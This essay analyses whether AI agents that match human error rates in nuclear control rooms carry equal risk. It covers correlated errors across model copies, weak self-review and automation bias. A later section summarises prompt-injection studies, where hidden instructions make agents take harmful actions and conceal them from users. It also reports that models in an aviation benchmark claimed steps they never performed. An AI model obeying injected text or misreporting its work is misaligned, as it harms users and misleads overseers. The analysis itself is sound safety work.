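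Developers have fallen short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three spring 2025 reports on leading AI models with it and finds noticeable differences. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues looked at 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit.

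Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They had 153 people answer questions about images under four sets of conditions, and gave 20 AI models the same questions. Thirteen of the models outscored people when people saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six did when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, human accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the easiest and hardest conditions. A developer's choice of conditions could therefore have determined whether most of the models were reported to beat people.

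The agent in the prototype built by Park and colleagues receives the state of the plant as structured text, with a list of the actions available at that point. A control room operator has to find the same values on displays and pick the right control from a whole panel. THERP gives human error probabilities for misreading a display or a graph, but an agent that receives the values as text cannot make either error.

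This advantage is legitimate if the agent would receive the same text in the plant. "The same information" should therefore mean the same facts about the plant, available at the same time, even if the format differs. A test should not give the agent facts it would not have in service. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information that would not be available in the realistic setting. In an extreme case, an agent that had seen the answer key to a simulated accident could look up the fault that the operator had to diagnose.

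The right participants for a human baseline depend on the claim it is meant to support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample makes sense for comparing AI with people in general, but a baseline for a reactor operator's job needs qualified operators. Professionals rarely made the errors that Yang and Park's students did, so an AI system could match the students and still be much worse than the people it would replace.

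A human baseline also needs enough participants, and a large number of trials doesn't make up for having few people. Suppose that ten operators each make 300 selections and make three errors between them, a rate of 0.001. If one operator made all three errors, that person's rate is 0.01 and the other nine made none. Another ten operators might include nobody like that, or two people, and the baseline would change accordingly. An AI model costs less to test, but the result applies only to the version tested. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because an agent's reliability may decline unnoticed as the systems around it change.

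### Comparisons on the same simulator

Research on AI agents in nuclear simulators has not yet compared them with operators. Park and colleagues say that they neither evaluate their agent's performance nor compare it with people's. Their test run, with two accepted actions and four deliberately faulty ones, was meant only to show that the log works. They leave it to future experiments to compare the paths that operators and agents take through a procedure. Such a comparison would show where the two diverge, as well as whether both reach the right result.

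Other test environments would not supply the missing comparison on their own. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing benchmarks cover only the few professions with public test environments, and names reactor safety monitoring among the jobs people expect agents to do. *NRT-Bench* (2026) does use language models as control-room operators, mainly to study hostile inputs. But its plant model has only 14 continuous variables and 11 subsystems, and no operating data from a real plant. An error rate measured on that plant model can't be compared with an HEP for a licensed crew in a full control room.

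The licensing exams that Gore and colleagues analyzed would be a better starting point. An AI system would have to complete about 375 comparable tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 0.8%, the lower end of the range for operators. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.4% would have only about a 22% chance of passing this test. A longer test that allowed a few failures would pass such a system more often.

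Grading would need as much care as sample size. Operators failed an exam task even if a colleague corrected their mistake, so an AI agent should be graded as failing a task if screening software has to block one of its actions.

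## Whether equal error rates bring equal risk when failures are shared

Premise 3 of the argument for the human benchmark is that equal error rates bring equal risk. The analyst built the plant's risk model around a person, whose colleagues catch some mistakes and whose bad day usually affects only one plant. If an AI system takes a long version of the licensing exam and fails exactly as often as the operators do, the premise looks obvious in this model, because the analyst only replaces the operators' error probability with an equal one. But the rest of the model still assumes a human operator.

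### A thousand sites running one model

Suppose 1,000 sites each need the same action on the same day. If each site has an operator who errs independently with a probability of 0.001, one error is expected across all the sites. The expected number is also one if every site runs the same AI model with the same error probability. But in the extreme case, anything that causes one copy of the model to err causes all 1,000 to err.

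| | Independent operators | One model, extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 10 or more errors | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 sites fail | 1 in 10^3000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Real systems will be somewhere in between. If the errors at any two of n sites have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is:

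√( np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

With 1,000 sites and an error probability of 0.001 at each, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 1 if operators err independently, 20 if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and 32 if all sites always fail together.

If the harm from each failure adds up, correlation between failures doesn't change the long-run total, and premise 3 holds. It fails if the thousandth failure does more harm than the first. A plant whose backup generator won't start can borrow equipment and staff from its neighbors, but not if their generators have failed too. A risk model that covers one plant at a time won't show this effect. It could show the same problem inside a plant, where two backup generators protect against each other's failure. With error rates of one in 1,000, two people who each set one generator and err independently would leave both generators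 on manual once in a million times, while one model that sets both could do so as often as once in 1,000.

The extreme case also requires every copy to meet the same troublesome input at the same time. A regional storm, a faulty software update or an attacker could cause that. Perhaps more often, the copies would meet it on different days. The first failure would then be a warning, and the developer could correct every copy at once, which is much quicker than retraining 1,000 operators. This advantage depends on someone noticing the first failure and telling the other sites.

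### How closely AI errors coincide

Copies of one model come fairly close to the extreme case when they get the same input. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, failed 2.2% of single runs. If its runs failed independently, four runs of a question would all fail about twice in ten million tries, but the rate calculated from the results is 2.1%. So when one run fails, three more runs would also fail roughly 95% of the time. For the other 17 models, the equivalent figure is between about 52% and 71%.

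Other tests of repeated runs had similar results. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models followed paths through 300 images, three times each. Each model tended to fail on the same images across runs, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.64 and 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colors 42% to 74% of the time. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models.

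However, a model that fails on one input can still succeed on a similar one. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four. Questions in the same family differed only in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only slightly raised the chance of failing the other three, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. Plants with slightly different panels and readings might therefore not fail together even if they all ran the same model. The study tested single questions rather than control-room procedures, so it is hard to know how far this protection extends to plants.

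Buying models from different companies gives limited protection against shared failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal knowledge, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

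Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another: whether it follows, contradicts or neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For nine models, the result is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different companies.

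Even these correlations may understate the chance that all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Some of the 17 could be mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would look the same as an error shared by every model.

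Operators' errors aren't independent either. Operators train on similar simulators, follow similar procedures and find the same emergencies hard. In the earlier illustration based on the Halden experiments, missing radiation readings account for most failures to isolate a ruptured steam generator. With those numbers, the errors of two crews facing the same rupture would have a correlation of about 0.41, although neither crew affects the other. That is as high as Kohli's figure for different AI models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favors the people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people chose.

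A fleet of different AI models might therefore be no more prone to shared failure than a group of human operators in hard situations. The case against premise 3 is much stronger for a fleet that runs copies of one model, which is also the cheapest arrangement.

### When the checker is a copy

An operator's HEP can be tolerable because a colleague is there to catch the error. If a copy of the AI takes over the colleague's job, the correlation between their errors determines how much protection is left. For two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both err as:

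P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5%, both err together 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and as much as 5% of the time when they are not. Knowing the individual error rates is not enough to determine whether the errors are independent.

If the two rates are equal, the formula turns into THERP's dependence equation, with the correlation in place of the weight. Measured correlations between AI errors can therefore go on the same scale as THERP's assumptions about people. Here both the first system and the checker have an error rate of 0.001:

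| Second check | Correlation | Chance that both err | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.000001 | 99.9% |
| Second operator, low dependence | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 95% |
| Different AI model, Kohli's average | 0.39 | 0.00039 | 61% |
| Second operator, high dependence | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 50% |
| Copy of the same model, path-tracing range | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.00064 to 0.00096 | 4% to 36% |

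The AI rows are rough estimates because the researchers measured these correlations on tests where models err far more often than 1 time in 1,000. The correlation could be different for rare errors.

In Bell and Swain's generator test, the second operator cut the chance that the generator stays on manual from 0.9% to 0.054%. If an AI matched the first operator's 0.9% and a copy of it did the check, then with the correlations in the last row the generator would stay on manual between 0.58% and 0.86% of the time, 11 to 16 times as often as with two human operators. The AI would meet the human benchmark for the operator's task, but nearly all the benefit of the check may be lost. The loss would be smaller in the leak emergency, because Bell and Swain expected the second operator to catch only half of the errors there.

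The NRC's newer guidance, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), lists five relationships that can make one human failure event depend on another: shared functions or systems, shared location, shared personnel, shared procedures, and closeness in time. Two copies of a model are the same "personnel" in a stronger sense than any two shifts of one crew, so an analyst following this guidance would closely examine whether their failures are dependent.

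The table treats checking as doing the task again, but a reviewer sees the first answer and might do better or worse than someone starting fresh. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

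AI reviewers also have trouble telling good work from bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on ten models that each reviewed pairs of programs, one wrong and one correct. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs, which would have caused a lot of unnecessary work.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it, so about 63% of all failures had a warning that every agent ignored. Human crews can also ignore such warnings, as the Halden crews did when they failed to question faulty level readings.

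Self-review can still help, though. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as reviewers of their own and each other's code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 21 failing programs and broke six working ones. Claude fixed three of its own and broke three. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke five, while GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's and broke 13. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence. A plant would have to measure the benefit of its intended check with the specific pair of systems, rather than assume THERP's weights or no benefit.

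### Errors that do more harm or are harder to notice

Two systems with the same error rate can differ in how much harm their errors do. Suppose an operator makes a wrong selection once in 1,000 times, and one in 100 of those wrong selections disables a safety pump. The pump is then lost once in 100,000 selections. If an AI makes wrong selections just as often, but one in ten of them disables the pump, the pump is lost ten times as often.

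*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of this kind in simulated aircraft emergencies. It put 12 models in the role of the pilot who monitors the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems while another pilot flies. Each model handled 73 emergencies three times, without the aircraft's emergency checklists. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max both succeeded in about 59% of runs. But Gemini broke a safety rule, such as the rule against trying to restart an engine after a fire, in about one of its 219 runs (0.5%), while Qwen did so in about 21 (9.6%). Most of Gemini's failures were incomplete but safe. An assessment based on the success rate alone would have rated the two models equally.

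The harm also depends on how soon someone notices the error. If people noticed an operator's errors with the generator within a day, but an AI's only at the next monthly test, the same error rate would leave the generator out of service for 30 times as long. Some of the failures that Yuan and colleagues describe would be hard for a coworker to notice. Models sometimes reported completing steps they had never carried out. In one run, Qwen read an active electrical fire warning and decided it was probably left over from a fire that had already been put out.

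A system that expressed doubt when it was wrong would be easier to supervise. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Disagreement between repeated runs of a model is another possible warning sign, but a weak one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1, an older model, to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers in a set agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

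### The person who supervises

A plant that gives the operator's task to an AI will probably keep someone to monitor it. This may not fully restore the lost check, because people check a machine's work less carefully as they come to trust it. Researchers call the resulting errors automation bias. The person may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or may follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

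Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews experiments on how automated advice affects people's accuracy, most of them in medicine. In a large randomized study, advice from an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased advice made no significant difference. In another experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that the researchers had rigged to be wrong. Across several studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

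AI assistance may still help overall despite these numbers. If the gains and losses in the randomized study applied case by case, the AI would have to give bad advice in about 20% to 28% of cases before it did more harm than good. But the supervisor's main job is to catch bad advice, and bad advice makes people less accurate. This is a problem for the human benchmark because a supervisor who agrees with an AI's errors is no longer an independent check on them.

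Professional experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Adding a second person may not help much either, since teams in one set of experiments were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed.

Rare errors are harder for a supervisor to catch. An AI that errs once in 1,000 actions and takes ten actions a day makes about one error every 100 days. Bell and Swain noted that people checking a switch tend to see what they expect, and a supervisor who has watched three months of correct actions has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. Stein cites aviation research in which more automation improved flying and reduced workload but made pilots less vigilant towards their main instruments.

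The size of this effect among reactor operators is unknown. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never done the job by hand can review it. Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", feeding operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. Until someone measures how often supervisors catch an AI's errors in realistic conditions, a risk analyst has no sound basis for giving them the recovery credit a human colleague would get.

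### Adding an AI and substituting one

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing AI systems on their own can make them look more dangerous than they are. The paper criticizes LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues created to test how well AI models recognize laboratory hazards. By Radpour's account, Zhou and colleagues judged current models unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a laboratory would not have to rely on the AI alone. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, the two together miss 6%, because 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Adding an AI that is worse than the researcher would then cut missed hazards by 70%. If a tired researcher on a night shift misses 50% of hazards, adding the same AI would reduce that to 15%.

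This is a good argument, and safety engineers use the same reasoning whenever they add a second layer of protection. As Radpour acknowledges, the 6% holds only if the errors are independent and the researcher acts on the AI's warnings. The table applies the formula for joint errors to the same example.

| Situation | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 20% |
| AI alone | 30% |
| Both, with independent errors and every warning heeded | 6% |
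| The same, but errors have a correlation of 0.39 | 13% |
| Independent errors, but the researcher heeds half of the warnings | 13% |
| Correlation of 0.39 and half of the warnings heeded | 17% |
| Independent errors, half of the warnings heeded, and the researcher's own misses rise to 35% | 23% |

Adding the AI helps in every case except the last, where the researcher has become careless because the AI is also watching. If the researcher heeds half of the AI's warnings, the benefit disappears once their own miss rate rises from 20% to about 31%. If they heed every warning, the benefit lasts until their miss rate reaches 67%.

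Kelly and colleagues found some evidence for the first condition, that people and models have trouble with different types of question. Across 19 types, human and AI accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and well on counting objects, where the models were weak. The study compared types of question rather than individual errors, but it suggests that a person and an AI may make a better pair than two AIs.

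The second condition is more doubtful because of false alarms. Radpour regards these as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard. That may be right in a laboratory with many hazards, but it is less convincing for an operator who errs once in 1,000 actions. If the AI checker objected to 41% of correct actions, like the least severe of the strict code reviewers, the operator would get about 410 false warnings for each real error and would soon stop reading them.

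Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This reduction of about 45% is large, but smaller than the 70% reduction in the laboratory example.

Radpour cites in support *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that is the broadest evidence on such combinations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, which supports Radpour, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, as in Radpour's example, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

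An AI that passes the human benchmark is at least as good as the operator, so a plant that keeps the operator as supervisor may be in the less favorable situation. Few of these experiments resemble a control room, where errors are rare and the supervisor may have hours to notice one. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a human supervisor will make up for the check the plant has lost.

Radpour argues for adding an AI to the researcher's work, but the human benchmark is a rule for replacing a person with one. Suppose the researcher and the AI each miss 20% of hazards. If the AI replaces the researcher, the laboratory still misses 20%. If it works alongside the researcher, who stays just as careful and heeds every warning, the laboratory misses between 4% and 20%, depending on how often they miss the same hazards.

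## Whether the human figure covers deliberate attempts to cause errors

An analyst who puts an HEP into a risk model assumes that errors are accidental. Premise 3, that equal error rates mean equal risk, also has to hold when someone is trying to make the operator or the AI fail.

### What the THERP handbook leaves out

Swain and Guttmann exclude all "malevolent behavior", including sabotage, which they describe as "deliberate behavior calculated to produce a harmful effect". They do include intentional errors, in which operators break a rule because they think their own way is right or better. In one of their examples, operators loosen equipment tolerances because managers have harshly penalized staff for unnecessary shutdowns. The psychologist James Reason draws a similar line in *The Human Contribution*, where he says that people who violate procedures usually do so deliberately but don't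 intend the harm, unless they are terrorists or saboteurs.

Nuclear organizations deal with malicious insiders separately from HRA. The US Department of Energy has "human reliability programs", which are unrelated to HRA despite the name. According to *Human Reliability Program Workshop*, these programs continuously evaluate people with access to sensitive materials and facilities, with methods including psychological assessments and security reviews. An HEP therefore leaves out the risk that an operator causes errors deliberately. Replacing the operator with an AI would remove one possible saboteur, but the people who install and maintain the AI could still commit sabotage.

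An HEP of one in a thousand describes errors that nobody is trying to provoke. An operator tricked by an outsider still means well, so the resulting mistake would count as an error under Swain and Guttmann's definition. But their figures come from ordinary work, related experiments and their own judgment, and they did not study plant security tasks. An analyst using SPAR-H could treat a display falsified by an attacker as misleading, which would raise the HEP for an action from 0.001 to 0.05. The risk would still depend on how often attackers falsify displays, and attackers can choose the worst moment to do it.

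### An input that fails one time in 100,000

Suppose an AI system picks the right switch on every input except one in 100,000, and always fails on that one. In ordinary use its error rate is 0.00001, a hundredth of the operator's 0.001. In a plant that needs ten such actions a day, the first error would occur after about 27 years, on average.

An attacker with access to the same model can test inputs privately. Random guessing takes 100,000 tries on average to find an input that causes a failure, and about 300,000 tries give a 95% chance of finding one. If each try costs a tenth of a cent, 300,000 tries cost about $300. The attacker can then cause a failure at any site that runs the model, whenever they can get that input to the system.

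Let f be the share of inputs that come from the attacker, and a the probability that one of them causes a failure. Then:

overall error rate = (1 − f) × 0.00001 + f × a

If every input from the attacker causes an error, the AI's error rate reaches the operator's 0.001 once the attacker supplies about one input in 1,000. If only half of them cause errors, the attacker has to supply about one in 500.

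The example assumes that the same input fails every time. If the model instead failed at random once in 100,000 runs, whatever the input, the attacker would have no failing input to reuse. Real models are somewhere in between, as the tests of repeated runs showed. The attacker also needs a way to get inputs to the system, which is harder if it reads only plant instruments than if it reads email. On the other hand, random guessing is slow, and a skilled attacker would start from attacks that had worked on other models.

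### How often people fall for deception

An attacker could also target the human operator, so the AI's failure rate under attack should be compared with the rate at which people fail under attack. The largest samples for the human rate come from tests of phishing, in which an email tricks the recipient into following a link or giving away a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzed ten simulated phishing emails that a California hospital system sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received about one a month for eight months. Depending on the email, between 1.8% and 30.8% of recipients clicked the link, with an average of about 12.7%. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Employees who received training after clicking had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage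 points lower than those who received none.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same average for 19,341 university employees, who clicked on 12.5% of 192,840 emails between 2016 and 2020. Clicking on a link may do no harm, but in the campaigns that tracked submissions of login details, recipients submitted theirs for 3.0% of the emails, which is still 30 times an HEP of one in a thousand. If an attacker sent such an email to 100 people who responded independently, the chance of getting at least one set of login details would be about 95%.

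The phishing rates come from office, hospital and university staff reading email. If a caller asks a licensed operator to open the wrong valve, the operator has a procedure and instruments that may show something is wrong. The phishing rates show that deception can make people err far more often than the HRA tables suggest, but they don't measure how often it would succeed in control rooms.

### How often attackers hijack AI agents

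The nearest equivalent for AI agents is prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal that action from the user in its final reply.

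About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers were not running out of attacks that worked. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Anthropic gives figures for newer models in its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5. The company used 1,130 attacks from a follow-up competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

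Anthropic also used an automated attacker that learns from its failures, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of these attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Software that screens what the agent reads cut the 13 scenarios to four.

| Target | Success per attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
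| Hospital employees (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8% to 30.8% clicked | 56% clicked at least once in eight months |
| University employees (Hydari and colleagues) | 12.5% clicked; 3.0% gave login details | 20% clicked on the next email after clicking on one |
| 13 AI models (Dziemian and colleagues) | 0.5% to 8.5% | At least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios for the most resistant model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
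| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, attacker that adapts (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |

Every rate in the table is above one in a thousand, for people and AI alike.

The AI figures depend heavily on the setting and the model. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of single attempts when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a tightly constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Five months later, Anthropic's automated attacker beat Opus 5 in only one of 14 scenarios with a graphical interface. It succeeded roughly 15 times in that scenario, a rate of about 7.5% per attempt, which averages to 0.54% across all 14.

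The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios. This result is strong but statistically compatible with a weakness in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance improved again in Claude Fable 5.1. But The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has conceded prompt injection may never be fully solved.

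### Rehearsal, suspicion and reporting

Claude Opus 5 seems to resist a single attack better than people resist a phishing email, but the two tests were very different. Employees received about one standard email a month. The competitors attacking AI models could see the agent's whole conversation, knew which action they had to provoke, and could revise an attack as often as they liked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Clicking a link is also a smaller mistake than carrying out a harmful action.

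The per-attempt rates understate the danger from an attacker who can test attacks beforehand. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had worked against, at least half worked again. An attacker might need about 200 private attempts to find one that works against Claude Opus 4.5, but using it on a plant running that model would then have roughly a 50% chance of success, a hundred times the published 0.5%. The 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

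People vary more than copies of a model do. Even the most effective email in the hospital study failed with 69% of its recipients. An attacker can test emails on the public, but not on an exact copy of the operator they are targeting.

A person might also grow suspicious after several attempts, whereas the models in the competition started each attempt with no memory of the previous ones. The phishing data only weakly support this advantage. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked on one phishing email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap comes from lasting differences between people, but even after allowing for those, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page made another click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely.

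Developers can train a model on known attacks and update every copy, but this doesn't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, so the number of successes is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses a developer has found or fixed.

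The human advantage with the best evidence is that people tell others about suspicious messages. The university employees reported 5.6% of the emails. At that rate, if 100 people receive the same email and respond independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 99.7%, and the security team can then warn everyone else. Phishing tests can leave out part of this protection. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which sent more than 13,000 test emails during 2024, was designed to limit the risk of employees warning one another. In a control room, an operator who doubts an instruction can ask the person at the next desk or call the supposed sender back.

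A simple model shows how much reporting matters. Suppose that an attacker makes attempts one at a time, and that each either succeeds with probability s or leads to a report that ends the attack with probability r. The chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone stops the attack is:

P(attacker succeeds) = s / (s + r)

With the university figures of 3.0% for giving login details and 5.6% for reporting, the attacker succeeds about 35% of the time. An AI with Claude Opus 5's failure rate of 0.2% per attempt and no way to raise an alarm would eventually fail if every attempt had the same chance of success. If the AI raised the alarm as often as the employees did, the attacker would succeed about 3% of the time. Raising it on one attempt in 270 would be enough to match the employees. This calculation favors the defenders, because an attacker could send all the emails at once or rehearse where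 nobody can report anything.

### A fair test under attack

A fair comparison would give the same attackers the same goal against an operator and an AI, such as getting a particular valve opened in a plant simulator. The attackers would have the same time, money and knowledge of the plant in both cases, and could change their approach after each failure. Both targets would keep their normal defenses, so the operator could consult colleagues and the AI would have its screening software. The attackers could also rehearse on whatever they could realistically obtain, which might be a copy of the AI but only a stand-in for the operator.

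The researchers would mainly measure how much effort the attackers needed for their first success. They would then repeat the successful attack on other operators and other copies of the AI, and record how soon anyone noticed. An average error rate would hide these differences. An attack that took a month to devise and worked on one operator in ten would be a much smaller threat to 1,000 plants than one that took as long and worked on half of all copies of the AI.

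None of these phishing or prompt injection studies makes this comparison. Ho and colleagues and Hydari and colleagues tested only people, and Dziemian and colleagues and Anthropic tested only AI models. Combining their rates would not provide the comparison, because the studies differ in their attacks, the attackers' knowledge and their definitions of success.

The test would also need to include genuine instructions that look unusual. An operator or AI that refused every unexpected order would defeat all the attackers but would also refuse a real order to shut down a pump in an emergency.

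## Where regulators already measure machines against people

The human benchmark is most advanced on the roads, where it is already law. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

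The UN regulation on automated lane keeping covers systems that steer and brake within a lane while the driver attends to something else. It treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UN's later work on general rules for automated driving has kept this comparison.

Neither phrase describes the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and they have far more than their share of crashes. If such drivers account for 5% of the miles and 40% of the crashes, everyone else has 60% of the crashes in 95% of the miles, a crash rate about 37% below the average. An automated car that only matched the average would then crash about 1.6 times as often as the careful drivers, and would fail the legal standard.

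"Careful and competent" is hard to test, so guidance attached to the lane-keeping regulation includes a model of an attentive driver. When another car starts to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is close to an emergency stop. If this driver would have avoided the collision, the system has to avoid it too.

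Suppose a car is traveling at 60 km/h and another cuts in at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by about 6.4 meters before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 meters before the speeds match, so the model driver needs a gap of about 10 meters to avoid a collision. If the other car cuts in 12 meters ahead, the system must not hit it. If it cuts in 8 meters ahead, the model driver would hit it too, so a collision does not count as preventable under the guidance.

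Unlike the operators in the HRA tables, the model driver never looks away and always reacts in the same time, so its HEP for noticing the other car is zero. A system that brakes just as fast but overlooks one car in 1,000 falls short of the model driver, while matching a typical HEP.

### Waymo's crash record

Once automated cars are on the road, their operators can compare their actual crash records with those of human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences.

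| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

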